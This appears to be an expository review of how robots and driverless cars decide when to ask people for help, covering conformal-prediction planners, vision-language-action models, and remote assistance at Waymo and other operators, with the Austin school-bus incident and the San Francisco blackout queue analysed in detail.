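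Ivanova and colleagues sort the ambiguous tasks by what the robot needs to resolve them. In 42%, the answer depends on the person's preference, as with the mugs, and the robot should ask. In another 42.5%, common sense is enough, and asking whether to wash the vegetables for a salad, for example, is a nuisance. The remaining 15.5% concern safety, such as which plate can go in the microwave. The robot should mostly work out these answers itself too, though an unnecessary question does less harm here.

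One study tested KnowNo, two other conformal methods and a simple baseline called Binary, in which the language model proposes one action and labels it "certain" or "uncertain". Most combinations of method and model either almost never asked or almost always asked, whether or not the task was ambiguous. The options in the conformal prediction sets matched the truly ambiguous objects less than 20% of the time. In most cases, Binary included the intended action more often than the conformal methods did.

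This does not refute the mathematics, because Ivanova and colleagues did not measure the coverage that KnowNo guarantees. They checked whether key words of the intended action appeared in the robot's options. When they ran KnowNo on its original kitchen tasks with GPT-3.5, they got results close to the published ones, with 79% success and questions in 80% of cases. The more likely explanation is that these language models' scores barely differ between a clear task and an ambiguous version of it. Calibration only moves the cutoff for those scores, so it cannot make the two versions easier to tell apart.

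The paper's text and results table are inconsistent about how bad the problem is. According to the text, LofreeCP was the only method that produced larger sets for the ambiguous task in at least 10% of pairs, but the table lists 16% to 40% for KnowNo with the four main models. Those models, which include GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B, are also several generations old.

Newer models still have this difficulty. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), three models received instructions to place pieces that were easy to confuse. They asked good questions, nearly all of which named the piece in doubt. They asked more often when their stated beliefs were more spread out, but the link was too weak to make that spread a reliable signal for when to ask.

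### Asking for an answer or for a demonstration

KnowNo's planner assumes that the robot can perform whatever action it selects. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops this assumption and adds a third outcome. The robot arm generates ten possible movements, and a learned simulator predicts where each would lead. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, describes the predicted results. A second vision-language model scores how well each description matches the instruction, and also scores the option "none of the above".

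Conformal prediction again produces a set of options. If the set holds one movement, the robot performs it. If it holds several options, the robot asks what the person wants. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks a person to correct it by guiding its arm. The robot therefore handles uncertainty about what the person wants separately from uncertainty about its own abilities.

Yuan and colleagues also changed how the model produces its scores. When told to put a block in the hole on the user's "dominant-hand side", a model tends to treat the user as right-handed and pick the right-hand hole with high confidence. In their method, the model first lists what the user might mean, with a probability for each meaning, and then scores the movements under each one. The left-handed reading then still affects the scores, and if none of the ten movements goes to the left, "none of the above"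 gets a substantial score.

In a test where a real robot arm put a cup into one of two bins, asking raised success on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points over an uncalibrated version, a difference of three trials in 20. People had to intervene during 6% of the robot's steps, compared with 10% when a person watched throughout and stepped in at will. However, Yuan and colleagues counted each spoken question as a single step, which amounts to setting c very low. The guarantee also holds only if the descriptions match what the movements would actually do.

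Sometimes a robot doesn't need to ask because it can look for itself. *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* (2026) describes a robot that responds to remarks like "I'm thirsty" by exploring the room for cups and drinks. Its planning success rate was over 80%. In the expected-loss comparison, looking again is a fourth option, which takes time but doesn't require a person.

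### Robots that turn images directly into movement

Much current research concerns *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), single networks that take camera images and an instruction and output motor commands. VLAs do not normally list options in words, so KnowNo's method has nothing to score. They also tend to keep moving when they should not.

*ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eight VLAs on simulated tasks with a false premise, such as an instruction to pick up an object that was not there. The models' success rates on the original task fell by at least 17 percentage points. Hou and colleagues compared each failed attempt with the same model's successful attempt at a valid version of the task, and found that the arm often still headed for the original object along a similar path. A lower success rate is therefore not enough to show that a model was being cautious. Adding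 an instruction to check the premises first did not reliably help, and it made some models worse at valid tasks.

Some VLAs start acting even without a meaningful instruction. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), the model π0.5 completed 31.6% of the tasks in one group without one, because it could guess the task from the scene. In another group, where several tasks were possible in the same scene, it completed 5.8%. With proper instructions, it completed over 90% in both groups. A model that acts on the most familiar interpretation of a scene will not stop to ask unless engineers add a mechanism that makes it do so.

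In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) add a small predictor trained to estimate how far the vision-language-action model's next movement is from what an expert would do. When the estimate exceeds a threshold λ, the robot asks the expert for the movement.

They calibrate λ on failures of the whole task. For each candidate threshold they run N test tasks and count the failures, F. They then calculate how likely it would be to see F or fewer failures if the true failure rate were exactly at the permitted limit ε:

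P(B ≤ F), where B follows a binomial distribution with N trials and probability ε.

A threshold passes only if a robot whose true failure rate equals the limit would be very unlikely to fail so few test tasks. The chosen threshold is the one that passes with the fewest requests. Suppose there are ten candidates, 100 test tasks, a failure limit of 20%, and an accepted chance of 10% that any bad threshold passes. For each candidate, the probability of so few failures must then be 1% or less, which allows at most 10 failures in the 100 tasks. Fifteen failures would be too many, since a robot with a true failure rate of 20% could produce that result by luck.

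On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, the method raised the average success rate of a VLA called π0-FAST from 62.8% to 72.0%. The robot asked at 49% of steps. Asking equally often at random gave 65.5%, so most of the gain came from choosing when to ask. With two other VLAs, success rose by about 11 percentage points and the robot asked at 21% and 33% of steps. Liu and colleagues met their success target in 11 of 12 settings, though some targets were as low as 35%.

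The "expert" here was another trained network, which responded instantly however often it was queried. A person could hardly supply a movement at every other step. This help is also closer to remote driving than to answering a clarification request, because the expert provides the movement itself.

Liu and colleagues store the expert's corrections so that the robot needs less help later, and it did ask less often. But each stored correction changes the robot's behaviour, so they have to recalibrate with new test tasks. A vehicle would also need recalibrating after a software update that altered its scores.

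### When perception is at fault

KnowNo's questions concern only the scene described in its text. Suppose the object detector mislabels the metal bowl as plastic and misses the real plastic bowl behind it. The description then lists only one bowl, so the instruction seems clear. The language model gives "put the plastic bowl in the microwave" a score of 0.97, the prediction set contains only that action, and the robot puts the metal bowl in the microwave without asking.

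Ren and colleagues describe this dependence on a correct description as part of their method's main limitation, and they designed their experiments to avoid perception errors. Their detector often confused toy foods of similar dark colours, such as peanut butter and a meat patty, so they kept these out of the same scene. For some harder tasks, including the one with the plastic bowl and the microwave, they assumed the robot already had the objects' locations. The published success rates therefore provide little evidence of how KnowNo copes with bad perception.

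Conformal prediction could in principle cover detector errors if engineers calibrated on the detector's real output and marked the right action according to the real scene, and if the detector then made the same errors at the same rate in use. In the calibration with 99 scenarios, at most nine values of κ can lie above q̂. If the detector gets four scenes badly wrong, they account for nearly half of those nine, and the cutoff has to drop for all the other scenes. If it gets ten badly wrong, q̂ is close to 1 and almost every option passes. The guarantee still holds, but the robot is of little use because it asks nearly every time.

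Researchers have begun to calibrate perception itself. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (2025) applies conformal prediction to the robot's map of which objects are where, so that the planner allows for labels that may be wrong. In *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026), a robot has to find in an image the object that an instruction refers to, and can ask for confirmation. For any given number of questions, conformal scores for the objects gave more accurate results than KnowNo's method, although the answers to the questions were simulated.

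These methods also have the problem that a cutoff can be right on average but wrong in particular cases. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) reports measurements showing that a camera's errors grow towards the edge of its field of view, so a single cutoff is too cautious in the middle of the picture and too lax at the edge. The paper's method calibrates separately for each region, which requires enough test cases from each.

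Those cases may not exist for rare situations on the road. If fewer than 1 in 100 of a car's decisions involve a dark traffic light, a 99% guarantee can hold even if the car is wrong at every dark light. Calibrating separately for dark lights would help only if the software can identify them and the calibration recordings include both individual signal failures and power cuts.

A power cut also violates the assumption that cases are independent. Many cars in a fleet meet unlit traffic lights on the same evening, and a fault in how the software interprets those lights will affect all the cars at once. Such conditions were almost absent from the calibration data. An error rate that engineers established over months of ordinary driving therefore does not limit the number of mistakes that night.

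## Putting the question to someone who can answer it

KnowNo's guarantee depends on the person giving the right answer. That is a mild assumption when a kitchen robot asks which bowl the user wants, because users know best what they want, even if they can mishear the question or change their minds. It is a much stronger assumption when a car asks whether a school bus has its red lights on, because the person answering is just another observer, who may have a better or worse view than the car.

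An answer about intent can therefore settle the question, but an answer about a fact is only evidence, and its error rate is the e in the expected-loss comparison. An answer can also give permission. A police officer who waves a car through a red light changes what the car may lawfully do, which a remote worker cannot do even if they can see that the junction is empty.

### What each person can see, know and authorise

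| Person | Can see | Knows best | Can authorise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | The view from the windows, if awake and looking | Where they want to go and get out | Choices about the trip |
| Person in the driver's seat | The road and the mirrors, after looking up | How the car feels on the road | A manoeuvre, or their own takeover |
| Remote assistant | The car's camera pictures and what its software has detected | The operator's procedures and similar past cases | What the operator and the law allow |
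| Police officer | The scene itself, including parts hidden from the car | Why the road is closed and for how long | Departures from the usual traffic rules |
| Bystander | The scene from another angle | Local facts, such as a flooded underpass ahead | Nothing |

Operators can train and test their remote assistants, but not passengers. However, the assistants depend on the car's own cameras. A passenger could be a useful check because eyes fail for different reasons than cameras do, but the passenger may be a child, asleep or in a hurry.

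Officers and bystanders are harder for a machine to consult. Their instructions mostly reach the car as gestures, which its software has to recognise and remember, and a bystander who waves the car on may be mistaken or playing a prank. But people on the spot can do things that support centre staff can't. After a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, a Waymo robotaxi blocked an ambulance, and a police officer got into the car and drove it out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

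The law partly determines how much a remote worker may authorise. Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a 2021 German law that makes a remote supervisor responsible for stopping a vehicle or authorising particular manoeuvres when necessary.

### How remote assistance works

Much of the public information about this work comes from letters that seven American operators wrote to Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the assistants who support Aurora's driverless lorries to the dispatchers who advise human drivers. Waymo's letter is the most detailed. When a Waymo car sends a request, the system passes it to a free agent certified for that type of request. Agents do not watch particular cars. A car may send a request even when its software could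 confidently proceed.

The agent can watch live video from the car's exterior cameras, rewind it, and study a 3D picture of what the software has detected, according to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024). The car and the agent communicate mainly through questions and answers. For example, if traffic cones stand in an unusual pattern, the car may ask which lane they are meant to close. The agent can also ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complicated cases, propose a path. Waymo tests applicants for colour blindness and spatial recognition, according to its *Advice not control* (2026). It had about 70 agents on duty at a time in February 2026.

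Other companies handle the exchange differently. A Motional car stops and sends a proposed plan, which the agent approves or replaces. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% now, because its cars have become better at changing lanes and going around things. Zoox agents can hear what the vehicle's microphones pick up and see what it detects and plans to do. Tesla goes furthest beyond assistance, since its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but said in February that nobody had used it outside training.

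Agents may have other tasks after an incident. After a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, an agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

Two delays affect the answer. The first is the time data take to travel between car and agent. At Waymo the median is about 150 milliseconds each way for American centres and 250 for those abroad. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, lists typical figures of 100 to 300 milliseconds across the companies that gave them, and notes that no research or federal standard has established how much delay makes remote assistance dangerous. The second is the time an agent needs to look, think and reply. At Waymo the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average.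 For a question about a traffic light or a bus, the agent's delay matters far more than the transmission delay, because the scene can change while the agent is looking at it.

A Waymo car keeps assessing the scene while it waits for an answer, and Waymo says its software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone responds. An Aurora lorry that gets no response is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

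All seven companies told the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. This protection works when the car can check the advice with its own sensors, as it can with a cyclist. It is much weaker for the fact the car asked about, since the car usually asks when its sensors can't establish that fact. If an agent wrongly answers that a signal is off, the car may have little evidence to contradict the answer.

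In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman argues that a remote helper can become a driver by providing a single additional input. He says a Waymo car arguably drops to Level 2, where a person supervises the driving, for the tens of seconds in which it seeks help. Waymo replies that its software does all the steering and braking and decides whether to use the advice. Both descriptions can fit the same exchange, because a person can supply the deciding fact without touching the controls.

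### The school bus in Austin

Such an answer led a Waymo car to pass a school bus in Austin. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes the sequence of events.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended both stop arms, the hinged signs on the driver's side. The road has two through lanes in each direction and no divider, and Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

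A Waymo car with nobody inside was coming the other way in the left eastbound through lane and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars in the next lane then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus in the right eastbound lane, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and so did the car behind it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

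The account establishes that the signals were on and that the agent's answer was wrong, but it does not explain why the agent got it wrong. The NTSB has not published what the agent's screen showed, how long the agent took, how confident the car's software was, or how the software weighed the reply. The NTSB also had not determined the probable cause, although a trade magazine titled its article *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). Human error may turn out to be part of the explanation, but the agent may also have had a poor picture or misunderstood the question.

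Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, writes that the passing traffic prompted the car to ask, but the NTSB gives only the order of events. If the software treated the other drivers as evidence that the signals were off, the evidence was poor, since School Bus Fleet reports thousands of violations around the district's buses that school year, most by human drivers.

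Senator Markey's office asks whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered old information. Neither seems a likely explanation, given what is known. The office's complaint about foreign licences concerns Waymo's staff in the Philippines, and this agent was in Michigan. The median delay of 150 milliseconds would hardly matter, because the bus's stop arms stayed out until after the car had passed, although the delay that morning could have been longer.

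Waymo's cars had also passed buses before this with no agent known to be involved. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. It said a software issue had contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a bus and then driving on. The school district had asked Waymo to stop operating near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure its cars would obey the law, but Waymo refused. The NTSB's preliminary account describes an exchange with an agent only for 12 January, so the share of these incidents that began with an agent's wrong answer is unknown.

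The recall may not have solved the problem. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), most of the incidents in the agency's earlier evaluation happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating the cars. The query, which is not itself a finding, will also examine what caused those incidents. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

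When the NTSB opened its investigation in January, it expected to need 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Its recommendations will not be binding, as Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, but they could reach other operators that use the same kind of prompts.

### How much a "No" should count

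Whatever the cause in Austin, a car needs a rule for combining an agent's answer with its own evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car is 90% sure that the signals are on, and that an agent answers such questions correctly 98% of the time, whether the signals are on or off. In 1,000 stops of this kind:

| | Agent answers "Yes" | Agent answers "No" | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Signals on | 882 | 18 | 900 |
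| Signals off | 2 | 98 | 100 |
| All stops | 884 | 116 | 1,000 |

Of the 116 times the agent answers "No", the signals are on 18 times, or about 16%. Bayes' rule gives the same figure:

P(on | "No") = (0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16

The agent gives a wrong answer only 2% of the time, but a "No" is wrong much more often than that because the car already had good evidence that the signals were on. A "No" is also the only answer that makes the car move. A "Yes" is wrong about 0.2% of the time and leaves the car standing still.

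In the live-lane example, the loss was 1,000 for wrongly going and 40 for staying put. With the same losses here, the expected loss from going is about 155 even after the agent answers "No", so the car should wait. It should go only if the chance that the signals are on is below 4%, and a single "No" would lower the chance that far only if the agent were right about 99.5% of the time.

The same answer can justify moving off when the car has weaker evidence that the signals are on. If the car were only 50% sure they were on, a "No" would leave a 2% chance that they were. The car's confidence also has to be realistic. If the signals are on in only 60% of the cases where the software gives 90%, a "No" leaves a chance of about 3%, and a car that used the 90% figure would wait too long.

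Designers therefore need error rates for both the software and the agents, measured on scenes that lead to questions. Those scenes are probably harder than average, because the car resolves most requests by itself before an agent replies. The companies' letters contain no such rates, and all seven companies declined to disclose how often agents intervene. Markey also asked about crashes and near misses that remote assistance had contributed to. Motional reported none, while Waymo and May Mobility treated the information as confidential.

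### Wording, pictures and second opinions

The Austin prompt combined the questions of whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so an agent could have answered "No" to either. "No" was also the answer that let the car proceed, so an agent who had missed the signals would give the same reply as one who had looked and found them off.

A safer prompt would ask about one observable thing at a time ("Are the red lights flashing?", "Is a stop arm out?") and offer "I can't tell" alongside yes and no. To release the car, the agent would have to confirm that the lights were off and the arms folded in. This takes longer, and Waymo measures its agents partly on handling time, so they would need to know that "I can't tell" won't count against them. Asking agents to approve a plan, as Motional does, is quicker, but it shows them the software's interpretation before they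 have formed their own.

A still image sent to the agent can show a flashing lamp as unlit, and a passing lorry can hide a stop arm for a second or two. A few seconds of video, starting before the car asked, would deal with both problems. A correct "No" can also become wrong if the bus driver extends the stop arms while the agent is typing. The system could attach the time of the picture to each answer, discard the answer after a few seconds, and have the car check again before it moves. Zoox says that its vehicles would not act on guidance based on old pictures if it conflicted with reality, but this depends on the vehicle detecting the conflict.

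A second opinion helps a lot if it is independent. If two independent agents both answer "No", the chance that the signals are on falls from 16% to about 0.4%. But agents who look at the same pictures can make the same mistake. If half of an agent's errors come from the picture, so that a second agent would repeat them, the chance after two "No" answers is still about 9%, which is too high for the car to go.

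A different source of information would help more than a second person watching a screen. Koopman mentions online services that track school buses, and School Bus Fleet reports on a HAAS Alert product that lets buses send warnings to approaching vehicles. A bus's position alone would help establish that the yellow vehicle ahead is a school bus on its route.

Designers also have to decide which answers may end a stop. One reasonable rule is to let any agent keep the car waiting but require stronger evidence before releasing it. At a school bus, the extra wait is usually short, because the driver folds in the stop arms and leaves. If the bus is parked and empty, however, the car may block the lane until somebody overrules it. A dark traffic light may stay dark all evening, so a car that never accepts a "go" from an agent will be stuck there. The evidence needed for release should therefore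 depend on how much harm a wrong "go" could do and how long the car would otherwise wait.

### Drivers who answer for the sensors

The person in the driver's seat can also fill a gap in what the sensors detect, without taking over the driving. Walch, Woide and colleagues (2019), in *Cooperative Overtaking*, tested this with 32 people in a driving simulator. Their automated car approached a slower vehicle that blocked its view of oncoming traffic. A touchscreen displayed the question "Would you like to overtake?" If the driver agreed, the car steered. Either the driver or the system could cancel while the car was still moving into the oncoming lane, and the system did so when it detected an oncoming vehicle.

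Before each request, the participants did a memory task on the same screen. In the first trials, there was no oncoming traffic when the car asked, and they approved after about 2.5 seconds on average. In the final trial, without warning, an oncoming car was about 246 metres away and travelling at 100 km/h when the request appeared. Their own car was following at about 70 km/h, so the two cars would have met in roughly five seconds.

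Only eight of the 32 waited for the oncoming car to pass and then overtook without any cancellation. The system had to intervene in 20 of the trials, in one case when the oncoming car was less than half a metre away. Participants who approved by holding down a button could cancel by letting go, and did so after a median of 0.12 seconds, compared with about 2 seconds for those who had to press a second time. Only eight people cancelled in time to be counted, so the comparison is weak. Drivers also checked behind them less. With oncoming traffic, only six of the 27 whose eye movements the researchers could analyse looked in the rear-view mirror before approving.

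Walch and colleagues deliberately made the task hard by having the car follow only 18 metres behind the slower vehicle, which narrowed the driver's view. They think this probably caused most of the mistakes. Some participants may also have relied on the system to stop them, and one reported approving and cancelling to get a better look. The researchers advise that the car ask earlier, keep a longer gap, move towards the centre of the road, and use eye tracking to refuse approval from a driver who has not checked the traffic.

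The wording may also have contributed. "Would you like to overtake?" is a question about intent, so a driver can truthfully answer yes without having looked to see whether the road is clear, which is what the car needed to find out.

In *Should I stay or Should I go?*, Pichen, Figalová and Baumann (2022) let 27 drivers shift an automated car sideways within its lane to see past a van before deciding whether to approve the car's proposal to overtake. The drivers did this in 83% of 486 trials, and more often when the van blocked more of the view. They approved 97.7% of the proposals. Each driver used two sets of controls. With the steering wheel and indicator, they took about 7 seconds on average to approve and looked at the road ahead for 97% of that time. With a touchscreen, they took about 14 seconds and looked at the road ahead for 77% of that time.

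Five of the approvals were wrong. The results section counts all five as accidents with oncoming vehicles, but the discussion says the other vehicle had to slow down or there was a collision. Either way, about one overtaking decision in a hundred put the car in front of oncoming traffic. That is far better than the surprise trial in the earlier study, though the traffic and the task were different. The rate would still be alarming on a real road, and these were alert young volunteers who had just practised with the controls, whereas a passenger in the back of a robotaxi would have a worse view and no practice.

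## Having enough people to answer

A remote agent serves a whole fleet, so how long a car waits for an answer depends on how many other cars are sending requests at the same time. Usually few are, but on the evening of 20 December 2025 in San Francisco, so many Waymo cars sent requests about dark traffic lights that the agents fell behind, and cars stood in the road waiting for answers.

### The San Francisco blackout

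A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city that Saturday, and traffic lights went out along major roads. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the state's robotaxi services, that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. In some cases the car also asks a human agent to confirm that it should go, and waits for a reply. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

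The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and Waymo reports no notable trouble in the first hours. At about 3 p.m. it started bringing some cars back to the depot, but only because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above their usual number. Answers slowed, and some cars stayed at dark junctions. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back to the depot.

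In those eleven hours, the fleet's cars stopped in the area 1,593 times for at least two minutes, each time needing outside help to continue. In over 96% of these stops, the car then drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it in the remaining 60 or so. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure counts stops, about two per car. Waymo says some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

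The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with Waymo, objects that shorter stops can also cause long traffic queues when the lights are out. It also notes that Waymo left out the number of confirmation requests, the response times, and how many cars stalled at junctions. Without those figures, outsiders cannot work out how often a dark signal led to a confirmation request or how long the answer took. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo withheld even the number of stops at a regulatory conference on 9 January, citing trade secrets. Waymo released that number three weeks later.

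### What the city recorded

San Francisco's transport agency, police, fire department and emergency managers presented their own evidence in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed in February. They found 42 separate reports of incidents with automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. In seven cases a stationary Waymo car blocked public transport, and one of the delayed vehicles lost 41 minutes.

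Three incidents affected the fire department. At 2:20 p.m. the first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it so other units could get in. A crew sent out in an ambulance at 5:14 p.m. came across a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. Shortly after 5:30 p.m. another car completely blocked Grant Avenue and delayed a unit on its way to a fire.

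The dispatchers who tried to get such cars moved also had to wait. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes, and in the end the mayor contacted the company himself. There had been an earlier warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls without an effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

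At a hearing before the city's Board of Supervisors on 2 March 2026, Waymo said the surge in requests had delayed its responses to both the cars' questions and the hotline calls. "Absolutely we did not perform well in that regard", said Sam Cooper, who works on the company's incident response, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo and the city still disagree about when the trouble began. Mary Ellen Carroll, the city's head of emergency management, testified that problems with the cars started almost immediately, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The car at the substation supports her account, since it was in the way more than two and a half hours before the surge Waymo describes, though it may have stopped for some reason other than a dark signal.

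The city's evidence has limits too. SFMTA concedes that it is hard to separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the outage. Its staff had more urgent work than writing reports, so 42 is probably an undercount.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies automated vehicle safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the problem an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. That seems right but incomplete. The cars needed so much help because Waymo had designed them to wait for a person at some dark signals and kept that rule as the fleet grew.

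Within days of the outage, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered several explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The wireless network might have failed, the cars might have rejected the agents' advice, or Waymo might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. Waymo's account of a backlog suggests overload, but it doesn't settle whether poor sorting made the overload worse. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. In that case, the order of the answers matters, because answering the third car in a line doesn't help until the first one moves.

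### How a queue fills up

A small model with invented numbers shows how quickly such a backlog can form. Suppose 800 cars share 20 agents, each answer takes 30 seconds, and a car that has asked stays where it is until the answer comes. The agents can then give at most 40 answers a minute. If a car drives for Z minutes before it meets a question and then stands still for W minutes, the fleet asks

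800 / (Z + W)

questions a minute.

If each car sends a question once every 30 minutes of driving on an ordinary day, the agents receive about 26 questions a minute from the fleet, which they can easily handle. If the questions arise independently, about 19 in 20 reach a free agent at once, and the average wait is a fraction of a second.

Then the lights go out, and each car meets a question after only 4 minutes. If answers still came within 30 seconds, the fleet would ask 178 questions a minute, more than four times what the agents can handle. The queue grows until so many cars are standing still that the rest ask only 40 questions a minute:

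800 / (4 + W) = 40, so W = 16.

Each question now keeps a car stopped for 16 minutes. A car drives for only 4 minutes in every 20, so 80% of the fleet, or 640 cars, is stopped at any given moment.

Whenever the agents are fully occupied, the same reasoning gives W = Ns/c − Z, where N is the number of cars, s the time per answer and c the number of agents. Here Ns/c is 20 minutes, so the trouble starts once cars drive for less than about 20 minutes between questions:

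| Driving time before a question | Time stopped per question | Share of fleet stopped |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 minutes | 30 seconds | 2% |
| 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 25% |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 50% |
| 4 minutes | 16 minutes | 80% |

When the driving time drops from 30 minutes to 15, the fleet goes from no noticeable delay to having a quarter of its cars stopped in the road. In the last case, if questions arise at random, half the fleet is stationary about four minutes after the lights fail.

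The evening in San Francisco was milder than the model's worst case, which produces 2,400 stops an hour. Waymo logged 1,593 long stops in eleven hours, or about 145 an hour, and its cars crossed many junctions with dark traffic signals without asking for help.

### Why the requests come together

*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites a calculation that 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, could support all driving in the United States. The estimate depends on assuming that a vehicle needs help only once every 397 hours, the rate at which Waymo's test cars disengaged in California in 2018, and for five minutes each time.

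Staffing calculations commonly treat requests for help as independent. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021), for example, models the need for supervisors with Poisson arrivals, which means that requests come at random around a steady average and one car's request does not make another's more likely. Under that assumption, a large fleet is easier to staff than a small one, because lulls in one place tend to offset peaks in another.

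A power cut breaks both this assumption and the one behind conformal prediction, because every car in the district faces the same question. In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) studied how to staff a support centre for driverless vehicles when requests arrive in batches. Batches make demand vary more, even if the average stays the same. On the ordinary day in the example, 13 agents are busy on average. With independent requests, the standard deviation of the number needed is about 3.6, so 20 agents are nearly always enough. If the same requests came in batches of 20 cars, the standard deviation would be about 12, and 20 agents would often be too few. A blackout also raises the average number needed.

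Waymo's software normally resolves most requests before an agent replies, but it can't rely on this when a traffic signal has lost power, because the signal stays dark however long the car waits. The stationary cars also add to the congestion, which creates new situations that prompt requests. If the system discards old answers, as it should, a car stuck behind another may have to ask again when its turn comes.

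A software fault, a flood or a lost network connection can affect many cars at once, just as a power cut can. Large numbers of robotaxis have also stopped at the same time in Wuhan.

### How many agents the operators have

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent, close to the 40 in the example. The true ratio at a given moment could be quite different, because some cars are parked and not every agent can answer every type of request. Waymo treats the ratio as confidential, and at the March hearing it declined to disclose it or to say when it would add capacity.

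The other operators disclose less. The table draws on the letters that Aurora (2026) and six other companies sent to Senator Markey in February and March 2026, and on the delays that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey obtained from them.

| Company | Agents | Location | One-way delay | Arrangements for busy periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About 70 on duty | Arizona, Michigan, two cities in the Philippines | Median 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) | Moves work between sites, can call in more agents |
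| Zoox | Not given | Several US centres | 333 ms at worst | Adds staff, moves sessions or offers fewer robotaxis |
| Tesla | Not given | Austin and Palo Alto | Not given | Palo Alto backs up Austin |
| Aurora | Not given | Coppell (Texas) and Pittsburgh | Not given | None described |
| May Mobility | "Relatively small number" | Ann Arbor | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | None described |
| Motional | Not given | Las Vegas | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | None described |
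| Nuro | Not given | United States | 200 ms | None described |

Transmission delays of a few tenths of a second matter little compared with a queue of several minutes. Arrangements for busy periods are more important, but four of the seven companies describe none. Waymo plans its staffing from projected mileage and records of requests by city and time of day. That should work for a normal Saturday, but the records cover few evenings like 20 December. Zoox is the only company in the table that mentions taking cars out of service when its agents are overloaded.

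### Shortening the queue

To keep waits short during the blackout, the fleet in the example would need about 100 agents, five times its normal number. The blackout would keep 89 of them busy, but on ordinary days 80 would have nothing to do. Keeping the extra agents on call would save money, but half the fleet is standing still after four minutes, and few people can get to a desk and log in that fast. On-call agents would also have less practice. Agents who normally serve other cities can help sooner, if those cities have no emergency of their own. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

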